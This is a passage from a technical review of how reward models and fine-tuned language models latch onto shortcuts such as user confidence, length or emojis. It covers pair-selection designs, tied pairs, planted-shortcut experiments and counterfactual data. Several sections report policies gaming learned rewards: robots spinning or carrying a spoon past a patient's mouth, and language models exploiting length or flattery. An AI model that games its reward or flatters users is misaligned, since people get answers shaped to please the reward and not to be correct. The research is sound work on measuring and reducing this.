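D-optimality treats all weights alike, but a developer may care mainly about a few suspected shortcuts. If she splits the information matrix into blocks for intended features ($c$) and shortcuts ($s$), the information about the shortcut weights that remains after estimating the intended ones is

$$K_s=M_{ss}-M_{sc}M_{cc}^{-1}M_{cs}.$$

She can then maximise the determinant of $K_s$. This gives the same answer as before when there is one feature of each kind, as in the claims example, but with many intended features it can favour different pairs, especially pairs of equal quality that differ only in the shortcut. If annotators mostly ignore the shortcut, they will choose each response in such a pair about half the time. The pair then carries about 2.4 times as much information about the shortcut's weight as one with the same shortcut difference where better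 quality puts one response two points ahead.

These are tied pairs, except that annotators choose the winner, so the labels show whether annotators reward the shortcut.

The best design also depends on the weights the developer is trying to learn, because $p_i$ depends on them. With a single feature, the information $z^2p(1-p)$ is highest when the better response scores about 2.4 points higher, which means it wins 92% of the time. The ideal feature difference is therefore 2.4 if the true weight is 1, but 0.8 if the weight is 3. In the second case, a developer who used 2.4 would get about 91% less information.

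Mukherjee and colleagues replace the unknown factor with a lower bound, which loosens their guarantees by a constant. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, use the starting model's weights and prove that this loses little if training doesn't move the weights far. A developer can also collect labels in batches and update her estimate after each batch.

### What researchers have optimised

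Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the worst squared prediction error of their D-optimal method, Dope, shrinks roughly as $d^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of labelled lists of a given length. They also give an example of how random selection can fail, which resembles a dataset with few conflict pairs. Only one list out of $L$ contains any information about a certain feature, so random selection picks that list once in $L$ draws on average, and the error bound grows with $L$.

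In a test on 2,000 questions from HH-RLHF, a model trained on 300 labels selected by Dope put as few pairs of answers in the wrong order as one trained on 1,000 randomly selected labels. In a synthetic test, Dope needed 60 labels instead of 100. The labels in both tests came from a simulated annotator whose choices followed a weighted sum of the features. The learned model had the same form, so the savings might be smaller with real annotators.

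In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) choose all the pairs before collecting any labels. They aim to minimize the gap in reward, on the worst prompt, between the best available response and the one the learned model picks. They prove that this gap shrinks roughly as $d/\sqrt{T}$ with $T$ labels, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. Their contribution is mathematical rather than a measured gain over random selection. They note that comparing two excellent but very similar responses reveals little, so the best responses are not necessarily the most useful ones to compare.

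Two 2025 papers applied optimal design to other kinds of training. Kveton and colleagues, in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, adapted D-optimality to DPO. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, describe that method's guarantee as a worst-case bound on the error of predicted score differences. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that act over many steps, where the only action sequences available to compare are those the learner manages to produce. To reduce the number of questions to annotators, they collect batches of these sequences and use optimal design to choose which ones people compare. They report that a small number of comparisons gave performance competitive with training on a known reward.

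Zhao and Jun argue that D- and G-optimality are the wrong criteria for preferences. Both consider only how uncertain a predicted score difference is, but if the whole range of plausible values is above zero, the winner is already clear. Their simpler algorithm picks the pair with the largest

$$D(z)-|\hat\theta^\top z|,$$

where $D(z)$ is the width of the uncertainty on either side of the estimate $\hat\theta^\top z$. In one of their examples, $d$ unrelated comparisons all have a score difference of 1, except for one with a small difference $\epsilon$. A G-optimal method needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to get every winner right, and theirs needs $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 against 200, leaving aside constants and logarithms. For a more elaborate algorithm they prove a bound on the number of labels whose main term is within a constant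 factor of the best possible, provided score differences are bounded.

On HH-RLHF, Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal selection did well at first and then improved slowly, which they attribute to its ignoring the labels already collected. They also had each trained model choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two other reward models tended to score the new method's choices higher, though some of the differences were within the margin of error and the scores may reflect shortcuts in those two models.

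In the two-feature example, both parts of Zhao and Jun's formula favour conflict pairs. With the original proportions, predictions are more uncertain for conflict pairs than for matching ones. If the model gives positive weights $a$ to truth and $b$ to confidence, conflict pairs also have smaller score differences, proportional to $|a-b|$ rather than $a+b$. Active selection could therefore reduce reliance on shortcuts as a side effect, but Zhao and Jun measured only accuracy and the number of labels.

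### When better average performance leaves the correlation in place

Han and colleagues focus on the final language model. An error in a weight matters to them only as far as it changes the model's responses, so they minimise

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I(\theta)\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_D$ averages $zz^\top$ over the chosen comparisons and $I(\theta)$ measures how strongly each weight affects the probabilities of responses. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO-trained model falls short of the best one, and both are proportional to this quantity divided by the number of labels.

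In simulations with 12 features, their design reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with Dope. It also beat random selection, especially when labels were few. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 50% or 60% of the pairs in HH-RLHF. In both cases, GPT-4.1 chose responses from models trained on the selected pairs more often than responses from models trained on arbitrary pairs. The design also did better in a smaller test with film reviews. None of these tests measured reliance on a shortcut.

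This criterion is a problem for shortcuts because $I(\theta)$ comes from ordinary prompts. In the claims example, truth and confidence have a correlation of 0.8 in ordinary prompts, and $I$ contains the same correlation if the starting model confirms and corrects equally often. The table gives the resulting estimation error for three ways of allocating the same number of labels. The last column repeats the calculation for prompts with a correlation of −0.8, as in a reversed-correlation test.

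| Share of conflict pairs among the labels | Relative error on ordinary prompts | Relative error on reversed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random selection) | 2.0 | 9.1 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 50% (D-optimal) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The criterion selects the middle row because dividing the weight incorrectly between truth and confidence rarely matters on ordinary prompts. Full balance scores no better than random selection on this criterion, even though random selection has more than four times the error of full balance on reversed prompts. To protect against reversal, a developer could calculate $I$ from prompts in which the correlation is absent or reversed.

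Most of the evaluations above have the same problem. Mukherjee and colleagues measured ranking errors, and Zhao and Jun measured accuracy, on pairs with the same correlations as the training pool.

All of these criteria also treat weights as quantities to estimate. Like balancing, they are therefore no remedy for annotators who reward the shortcut.

### A fixed set of features and an existing pool

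The calculations assume a fixed list of features that includes the intended one. In practice the researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained model uses to represent a text. Zhao and Jun took theirs from a small language model, Gemma 2, and trained only a single layer of weights on top. Mukherjee and colleagues used a random projection to compress each HH-RLHF question and answer from 768 numbers to six, and used the 36 products of those numbers as features. Six numbers seem unlikely to preserve much information about whether a particular claim is true.

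If truth is missing from the features, a selection algorithm can't distinguish a confident user who is right from a confident user who is wrong, so it has no basis for choosing between them. The estimated weight on confidence then includes some of the effect of truth. Full fine-tuning also changes the features themselves, so a design that was optimal for the starting model may not stay optimal.

A selection algorithm also needs a pool that contains conflict pairs. Without them, the determinant is zero whatever the algorithm selects. Han and colleagues enlarge the pool by generating more responses than they intend to label, up to 16 per prompt in their simulations. This helps with shortcuts in responses, but it can't add a prompt in which a confident user is wrong. Having the whole pool in advance also matters. Scheid and colleagues prove that if prompts arrive one at a time in an unfavourable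 order, no method is certain to learn the right weights, however many labels it collects.

### Choosing tied pairs by their effect on reliance

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, aim the selection at shortcuts directly. Their team includes three of the researchers who proposed training on tied pairs, and they ask which ties to add when a developer can't use them all. They measure reliance as the average squared score difference that the shortcuts produce on their own, $E=\mathbb{E}[(\tilde\theta_s^\top\Delta\phi_s)^2]$, and calculate how much a small dose of each tie would reduce it. For tie $j$ the answer, its influence score, is

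$$A_j=\frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\;K_s^{-1}d_j\big\rangle,$$

where $N$ is the number of ordinary pairs, $d_j$ is the difference in shortcuts between the two responses, and $m_j$ is the reward margin, the difference between the scores that a model trained on the ordinary pairs gives them. $\nabla_s E$ is the direction in which changing the shortcut weights raises reliance fastest. $K_s$ is, up to a constant, the matrix from the design aimed at shortcut weights, calculated on the ordinary pairs.

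The $\tanh$ term is the strength of the tie's push on the weights, which is zero if the model already scores the two responses equally. The last term shows whether the push reduces reliance once the other weights have adjusted. With several shortcuts, this term can have the wrong sign, so some ties increase reliance. For small doses, the scores of different ties add up, so the best set of a given size contains the ties with the highest scores.

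Moya and colleagues tested the formula on a linear model by adding each of 500 ties separately and retraining. The predicted changes in reliance had a relative error of 4.2% and the right sign in 99.8% of cases.

Calculating influence is expensive for a language model, and the exact formula requires knowing the shortcut features. The cheap alternative is to take the ties with the largest reward margins, ignoring sign, which requires only scoring each response. If the shortcut differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in the ordinary pairs, a tie's expected influence is proportional to

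$$m_j\tanh(m_j/2).$$

A tie with a margin of 2 should then help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5, whereas Zhao and Jun prefer small margins. A small margin in an ordinary pair suggests that the model's preference is uncertain, but the correct margin for a tied pair is zero, so a large margin is an error.

The researchers tried both methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was a version of the earlier hotel experiment, with seven shortcuts. To make a tie, a program replaced all seven in the better hotel's profile with those from another hotel's profile. In the other task, the model had to prefer a safe response to an unsafe one, and the safe response nearly always had more blue-diamond emojis. A program made ties by removing the emojis from the safe response.

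In the table, accuracy comes from a test with the shortcuts reversed, and reliance is the average squared margin on new tied pairs.

| Ties added | Hotels: accuracy | Hotels: reliance | Emojis: accuracy | Emojis: reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 5.12 | 59.3% | 5.15 |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 1.38 | 68.4% | 2.05 |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.70 |

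Without ties, the hotel model had an accuracy of 30.5% and a reliance of 27.38. Training on the 500 ties with the largest margins therefore gave most of the full pool's improvement on hotels, and on both tasks it worked better than training on 750 random ties.

A model could also become more accurate when shortcuts are reversed by learning to follow them backwards. Moya and colleagues checked for this with a test in which the shortcuts were unrelated to the right answer, so following them in either direction would lower accuracy. Selected ties still led to higher accuracy than random ones, at 92.9% versus 85.7% on hotels and 81.3% versus 77.5% on emojis. The rule that needs less compute did about as well as the influence score on hotels and better on emojis.

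Selecting ties also worked better than choosing them at random in a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B. With 500 ties, its accuracy on reversed hotels was 62.6% when the ties were chosen by largest margin, 66.2% when they were chosen by influence score, and 27.2% when they were chosen at random. On emojis, removing the shortcut by adding all the ties to the Llama model's training slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary test pairs, from 96.1% to 92.6%.

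These figures are for models trained from the start on ordinary pairs and ties together. When the researchers continued training a model that had already learned the shortcut, it did better with 100 ties but worse with 2,000 (80.2% on reversed hotels, against 95.3%). Its accuracy improved, but its measured reliance stayed above the starting level at every number of ties. Perhaps the extra training enlarged all of the model's score differences, which would raise the average squared margin even if the shortcut mattered less relative to quality. In any case, a developer who finds a shortcut in a finished model should probably retrain it from the start instead of continuing to train it.

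Selective Tie Learning still requires a pool of ties. Here, programs made the ties by changing a shortcut the researchers had planted. In natural data, someone has to judge which pairs are ties, and choosing the largest margins could make that person's mistakes more harmful. If one response in a supposed tie is really much better, a good model will correctly give the pair a large margin, and the rule will select it. Suppose 100 of 2,000 ties are mistakes of this kind. All 100 could be among the 500 selected, raising their share from 5% to 20%, and each would train the model to ignore a real difference in quality. A developer could reduce this risk by having a careful judge recheck only the selected pairs.

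Another way to use predicted effects is to change how much each existing pair counts in training. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) does this for reward models. According to Moya and colleagues, the method estimates how a model's behaviour responds to small changes in the data, then reweights preference pairs to move that behaviour in a chosen direction. This needs no new text, but it probably has the same weakness as repeating conflict examples when a large model trains long enough to fit every pair.

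## Controlled experiments with planted shortcuts

The proofs about linear models treat the intended feature and the shortcut as numbers given to the model. A language model has to detect both in text, and a user's tone may be much easier to detect than the truth of a claim. To find out how much this difference matters, researchers build datasets in which they choose the two features and how many examples go into each cell of the two-by-two table. They then check which feature the trained model follows.

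### Features that are easy or hard to detect

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT, an early language model. After fine-tuning on pairs of sentences, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two share all their words. It used this shortcut even though the training data contained counterexamples: 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were real implications, but 10% were not. The information it needed was also present in its internal activations, from which a simple classifier could recover who did what to whom more than 90% of the time.

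Lovering and colleagues proposed that a model's choice depends on the number of conflict examples and on how extractable each feature is, meaning how easily the pretrained model can detect it. To measure extractability, they trained a classifier to detect the feature, giving it the labelled examples in portions. Before each new portion, the classifier predicted the labels. The minimum description length (MDL) is the total cost of its errors in bits,

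$$\mathrm{MDL}=\sum_n -\log_2 p_n(y_n\mid x_n),$$

where $p_n(y_n\mid x_n)$ is the probability that the classifier, trained on the earlier portions, gives to the correct label. If it learns to detect the feature quickly, the total is low. The ratio MDL(shortcut)/MDL(intended) is above 1 when the intended feature is the easier one.

They then generated 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from templates. The intended feature was a rule of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, and the shortcuts included sentence length and the presence of certain words. Each dataset started with 2,000 sentences that had both the intended feature and the shortcut, or neither. The researchers added ungrammatical sentences that contained the shortcut, at rates from 0 to 50%. In the running example, the added sentences would be false claims from confident users.

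For each dataset, they recorded the lowest rate of conflict examples at which the model became almost perfect. This rate tended to be lower when the intended feature was more extractable relative to the shortcut, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. Both models could learn every grammar rule when there was no shortcut, so an inability to learn the rules doesn't explain their failures. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models tended to follow it even without any conflict examples.

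The 900 matching prompts in the running example determine only the sum of the weights on truth and confidence. These results suggest that what the model learned in pretraining determines how fine-tuning divides that sum. Lovering and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and didn't establish a cause. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) gives some further support. It fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on data that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well. RoBERTa learned to represent useful features early, but it needed a lot of pretraining data before it preferred the grammatical rule.

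### Reinforcement learning with an empty cell

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with rewards instead of labels. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, received the opening words of a film review and wrote a continuation, which a second model scored for sentiment. GPT-2 received a higher reward for positive text if the prompt contained the intended feature, and for negative text if it didn't. A share $p$ of the training prompts had the shortcut without the intended feature. Half of the rest had both features, and half had neither.

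In the "score" task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. A high rating called for a positive review, and the shortcut was the word "review" after the rating. In "film or movie", the intended feature was the word "film" and the shortcut was an opening "A". In "count spaces", the intended feature was whether the first few words contained an even number of spaces, which GPT-2 can barely detect, and the shortcut was a dash at the start.

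The table shows the share of conflict prompts GPT-2 needed in its training set to earn a high reward on such prompts. The last two columns, calculated from the contents of the training set, give the percentage of training prompts on which each of two bad policies would choose the right sentiment.

| Task | MDL ratio | Share needed | Conflict prompts out of 24,576 | Follow the shortcut | Always write negative text |
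|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or movie | 0.65 | 0.01 | 246 | 99% | 50.5% |
| Score | 0.57 | 0.05 | 1,229 | 95% | 52.5% |
| Count spaces | 0.19 | 0.5 | 12,288 | 50% | 75% |

In the tasks where the intended feature was easiest to detect, GPT-2 needed no conflict prompts at all.

In the last row, a share of 0.5 may have been enough to make GPT-2 abandon the dash but not to make it count spaces. When half the prompts are conflict prompts, following the shortcut is no better than guessing, but always writing negative text is right on 75% of prompts, including every conflict prompt. Cruz and colleagues saw the reward on prompts with both features drop sharply in this task when $p$ was high, and they suggest that GPT-2 had learned to always write negative text.

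Training never included prompts that had the intended feature but not the shortcut. In the running example, these are true claims from hesitant users. Cruz and colleagues tested the model on such prompts. Adding more conflict prompts to training helped in the score task, but in most of the other tasks the model still didn't reliably earn a high reward.

This is a predictable weakness of the design. Suppose a model confirms a claim only if it is true *and* the user is confident. With the coding from the running example, it confirms when

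$$s=T+C-1$$

is positive. The score is $+1$ for confident users who are right, $-1$ for confident users who are wrong and $-3$ for hesitant users who are wrong. All three answers earn full reward. For a hesitant user who is right, $s$ is $-1$, so the model corrects a true claim. A statistician would say that three runs can separate two main effects only if one assumes that the factors don't interact. Cruz and colleagues think the score task may have gone better because both of its features were particular tokens in fixed positions, which made it easier to find the intended one. A developer can avoid relying on such luck by filling the fourth cell, as the crossed prompt set does.

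Results were similar for a larger version of GPT-2 and for a task about toxic text. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature, so ordinary training probably fails more often than they report. Reinforcement learning may also need more conflict examples than supervised learning. In a toy task with strings of numbers, where the two features were about equally extractable, Cruz and colleagues' small transformer needed 10% conflict prompts to earn more than 0.9 of the maximum reward. Lovering and colleagues' supervised network made no errors on a version of this task with 0.1% conflict examples, but the networks and datasets differ too much for a clean comparison.

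### A ranking of features

A much larger experiment from 2026 compared 37 features of text, ranging from language and formality to lying, sycophancy and odd spellings. For each pair of features, the researcher had a language model write passages with all four combinations, then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to sort passages into two unnamed categories. The training data contained only two of the combinations, so either feature alone predicted the category. In one case, all the code had Spanish text and all the prose was in English. The researcher then tested the classifier on English code and Spanish prose, and found that it had learned to recognise Spanish rather than code. The passages made sense for 663 pairs of features. Each pair could be aligned in two ways (Spanish with code or Spanish with prose, for example), and training on both gave 1,326 comparisons.

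A single number for each feature, its strength, predicts most of the results. If $D_{AB}$ measures how far the classifier favours feature $A$ over feature $B$ in the two held-out cells, in log-odds, then

$$D_{AB}\approx S_A-S_B.$$

The feature strengths work much like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. After fitting the strengths on all pairs except one, the researcher correctly predicted which feature would win in the remaining pair 92.4% of the time.

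The language of the passage and the replacement of letters with digits were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the classifier was trained on emotional passages that contained lies and neutral passages that were true. When it was then given a neutral passage about the tides in which every sentence was absurdly false, it classified the passage with the true ones with high confidence. This is discouraging for developers who want a model to learn whether a claim is true, because nearly any shortcut may be a stronger feature.

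The ranking was similar in four other models with up to 32 billion parameters. In a 27-billion-parameter model, all the safety-relevant features were stronger than in the small one, especially harmfulness. Reward models and DPO, tested on fewer features, also tended to follow the same feature as the classifiers, at least when one of the two features was clearly stronger.

Telling the model which feature matters is a partial remedy. When the prompt described the intended feature and asked the classifier to ignore everything else, fine-tuning moved towards that feature in a large majority of cases, and in the larger model this worked even for lying. Unlike editing the inputs, however, prompting leaves the correlation in the training examples. It also did little for linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and that developers sometimes use as monitors.

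Strength explains only part of the outcome, because reversing the correlation between two features sometimes changed which one the classifier learned. It learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but confidence when the pairing was reversed. Reversing the correlation between sycophancy and hedging also changed which one it learned, which complicates the running example. The researcher looked for a rule that would predict these reversals but didn't find one. Results were also unstable when the features were similar in strength. About 40% of those training runs produced a classifier that gave the same answer to almost every passage, and repeating a run sometimes changed which feature the classifier learned.

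AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and no human reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The researcher's biggest worry is the quality of the generated passages. In one variation with six correlated features instead of two, fine-tuned classifiers and probes agreed less about which features were strong, so the ranking may be a poor guide to real data with dozens of shortcuts.

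### How many conflict examples to write

In a factorial design, the precision of an estimated effect depends on how many runs fall in each cell, so the recommended counts are the same whether a factor is politeness or truth. In the planted-shortcut experiments, however, the number of conflict examples a model needs depends on which two features are involved. GPT-2 needed 246 conflict examples to tell "film" from an opening "A", and it probably hadn't learned to count spaces after 12,288.

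A developer could therefore run a pilot before paying writers. She would fine-tune the model on matching prompts only, then test it on a few dozen conflict prompts for each suspected shortcut. If the model already follows truth rather than message length, she can pay for few conflict prompts about length and more about confidence. If she can't run this test, equal cells are still the sensible default, because they stop the shortcut from predicting reward however easy it is to detect. The model may still fail to learn a feature it can barely detect, and in that case she may do better to improve its knowledge first.

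It is less clear whether the number of conflict examples matters or their share of the dataset. Cruz and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed, so both rose together. The 2026 experiment on feature strength tried to separate them and found that the number mattered. If that holds generally, the developer can add conflict prompts and keep all her matching ones. But this seems hard to reconcile with Nagarajan and colleagues' image experiment, in which repeating the matching examples increased reliance on the shortcut although the number of conflict examples stayed the same. Until someone explains the difference, she should probably consider both the number and the share.

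The feature-strength experiment also tested whether three cells are enough. Adding one conflict cell, with labels that followed the weaker feature, moved nearly every classifier towards that feature. In 69% of pairs, the classifier also classified the missing fourth cell correctly. Classifiers failed systematically when the gap in strength between the two features exceeded about 12.7, which corresponds to odds of more than 300,000 to one in favour of the stronger feature. Most of the failures involved safety-relevant behaviours such as lying, so a developer who wants a model to respond to truth should include the fourth cell in the training data.

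An experiment on reading comprehension seems to contradict the rule about extractability. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) varied the share of examples on which a shortcut fails and looked for the point at which BERT scored equally well whether or not the shortcut worked. For the shortcut of looking for the answer in the first sentence, that point was 70%. In multiple-choice questions, it was 80% for picking options that contain a telltale word and 90% for picking the option that shares the most words with the passage. The shortcuts that were easier to learn needed fewer counterexamples, whereas the findings of Lovering and colleagues would suggest that they need more.

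The two experiments use different criteria, which may be enough to explain the discrepancy. Lovering and colleagues asked when the model stops making errors on conflict examples. Shinoda and colleagues asked when two scores become equal, which also depends on how hard the two groups of questions are. A question whose answer lies in a similarly worded sentence is probably easier for any reader, even one that uses no shortcut. For the similar-wording shortcut, and for one based on matching the type of answer to the question, the scores stayed unequal at almost every share of counterexamples. Making them equal could require so many counterexamples that the model learns to avoid the shortcut even when it points to the right answer. For two of the shortcuts whose scores did become equal, the first-sentence and telltale-word shortcuts, adding counterexamples beyond that point lowered the score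 on ordinary shortcut examples. Testing the model on counterfactual pairs, which change the shortcut but keep the question the same, would measure reliance more directly.

Shortcuts with more than two levels need care even in a planted experiment. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), a model judges a maths solution that comes with someone's opinion of it, a task close to the running example. In the strongly biased training set, the opinion "incorrect" accompanies 95% of wrong solutions and 5% of right ones. The remaining cases are split evenly between "correct" and "unsure". An unsure opinion is therefore as good a sign of a right solution as a favourable one, so a model could learn to react to criticism without learning to rely on praise. The balanced training set uses each opinion equally often for right and wrong solutions, so no opinion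 predicts whether a solution is right.

### Planted shortcuts in preference data

Most of these experiments train classifiers, and the largest model so far has 32 billion parameters. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and planted nine patterns in the responses or the tasks. It compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad instead of from pairs. Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. The table gives accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three models. It leaves out two instruction-following tasks on which most models scored close to zero.

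| Planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: right solutions contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7% | 77.5 → 78.1% | 80.2 → 80.7% |
| Maths: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3% | 78.7 → 77.9% | 80.0 → 75.1% |
| Documents: right answers contain certain words | 46.6 → 46.9% | 30.5 → 30.7% | 31.1 → 30.6% |
| Documents: right answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3% | 31.1 → 30.2% | 30.4 → 31.7% |
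| Documents: answer is in the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0% | 30.5 → 30.1% | 30.2 → 29.0% |
| Documents: preferred response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8% | 30.9 → 28.4% | 30.7 → 20.0% |
| Instructions: only three words allowed | 38.5 → 32.9% | 40.1 → 37.1% | 38.4 → 39.9% |

The patterns that only added a word or date hardly changed accuracy, but the models may still have learned them. A model that has learned to put the word "number" into every solution can still do the arithmetic correctly, and an accuracy test won't detect the extra word. The hotel experiments were more informative because they reversed the shortcuts at test time, so following them led to wrong choices.

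Accuracy fell most when 90% of the preferred responses were "no answer". That is closer to teaching the wrong behaviour than to planting a shortcut, and the models trained with supervised fine-tuning copied it. The 70-billion-parameter model had the largest drop, from 47.2% to 7.0%. The position of the answer is a better example of a shortcut, since the model can learn from it which part of the document to ignore. It lowered the supervised models' accuracy by almost 12 points.

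Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best training method depends on the task, with DPO and KTO doing better in maths and supervised fine-tuning doing better on questions about documents. But supervised fine-tuning also involved more training than DPO, with three passes over the data instead of one and a learning rate nearly seven times as high. DPO may have changed the models too little to teach them much about the documents or to do much damage. A fair comparison of reliance on shortcuts would train models with each method until they had learned the intended task equally well.

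### When the trained policy leaves the data behind

A learned reward adds a further problem, because training can lead the policy into situations that the preference data didn't cover. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with simulated robots. A program compared pairs of movements using the true reward, a small neural network learned a reward from those comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained a policy to maximise the learned reward.

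| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, 780 pairs | Success, 52,326 pairs | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 5.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 0% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

(The accuracy is for the largest dataset.) More data helped a lot with feeding but very little with the other two tasks. In all three, the reward model trained on the most data scored the failing policy trained on it higher than the policy trained on the true reward, so the problem was the learned reward and not the reinforcement learning.

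In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving it forward also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward forward movement, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Deleting irrelevant inputs didn't help because the shortcut relied on a relevant one. The dataset needed conflict pairs that ranked a spoon at the mouth above one behind the head.

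The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the data, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. This did no harm on the recorded movements, but the policy could spin much faster than any of them, and at those speeds the speed term outweighed everything else in the reward model. A language model can exploit length or flattery in a similar way because it controls its own responses. It doesn't control the prompt, so a shortcut there, such as the user's confidence, doesn't grow like this during training. When the shortcut is in the response, the developer should balance the common values and also include extreme ones, such as very long bad answers.

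Scratching failed because the relevant feature was hard to extract from the input, which fits the findings of Lovering and colleagues. The network received all the measurements needed to work out whether a scratch had taken place, but it had to combine contact, movement and force. When Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched, performance rose sharply. In another task, the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly. There, the larger datasets produced a reward that no longer clearly favoured the failing policy.

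Labelling errors made things worse, and accuracy on new pairs barely reflected this. Tien and colleagues also penalised the policy for departing from the recorded movements, similar to what developers do when they fine-tune language models. The policy exploited the penalty too, and performance fell further. They think it is more promising to ask for new comparisons repeatedly during training, which would let a developer add conflict pairs for shortcuts that appear only once a policy starts to exploit them.

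## Trials that edit the inputs: text classifiers and prompt cues

Real datasets contain many shortcuts that nobody has listed, unlike experiments where researchers plant a shortcut themselves. One way to deal with these unlisted shortcuts is to edit existing examples, changing whatever determines the right answer and leaving the rest of the text alone. Researchers first tried this between 2019 and 2022 on text classifiers, which only sort texts into categories. In later work, researchers edit the prompts of language models, where the shortcut, such as a user's opinion, is often easier to change than the right answer.

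### Film reviews with the opinion reversed

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowdworkers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative. Workers had to keep each review coherent and change no more than necessary. Some swapped adjectives, some added sarcasm, and some only changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Each revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65.

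The training set had 1,707 original reviews and one revision of each. The table compares BERT with a linear classifier whose only input is which words a review contains.

| Training reviews | Linear: originals | Linear: revisions | BERT: originals | BERT: revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both together | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
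| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

In the original reviews, "horror" was associated with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers had no reason to change these words, so in the combined set each appeared about equally often with both labels, and the linear classifier stopped using them. This is the crossed design again, with a positive and a negative version of every wording, and nobody had to identify the shortcuts first. BERT also did better on other kinds of text when it was trained on the combined set instead of 3,400 original reviews, with accuracy of 85.1% compared with 80.0% on Amazon reviews and 82.9% compared with 79.3% on tweets.

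Kaushik and colleagues did the same with SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone, partly because contradictions tend to contain words such as "no". A classifier given only the second sentences was right 60.2% of the time after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but only 32.4% of the time after training on 6,664 revised pairs, slightly below the 34.7% it would get by always choosing the most common label.

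### Why edited data often did no better

These gains partly reflect tests that contain the same kind of edits as the training data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 8,300 sentence pairs from the edited dataset (1,700 originals and their revisions) and tested it on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with text from ten different sources. It was no more accurate than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Adding the revisions to the 1,700 originals did improve accuracy, but adding ordinary pairs improved it as much.

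Minimal editing produces repetitive text. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one. If an edit takes as long as writing a new example, as Huang and colleagues assume, the developer gets less varied language for the same money.

The edited data also made models worse at handling negation. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found that the revisions strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction. Inserting "not" easily makes one sentence contradict another, so workers presumably did it often. On sentence pairs that contained a negation word but no contradiction, RoBERTa scored 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

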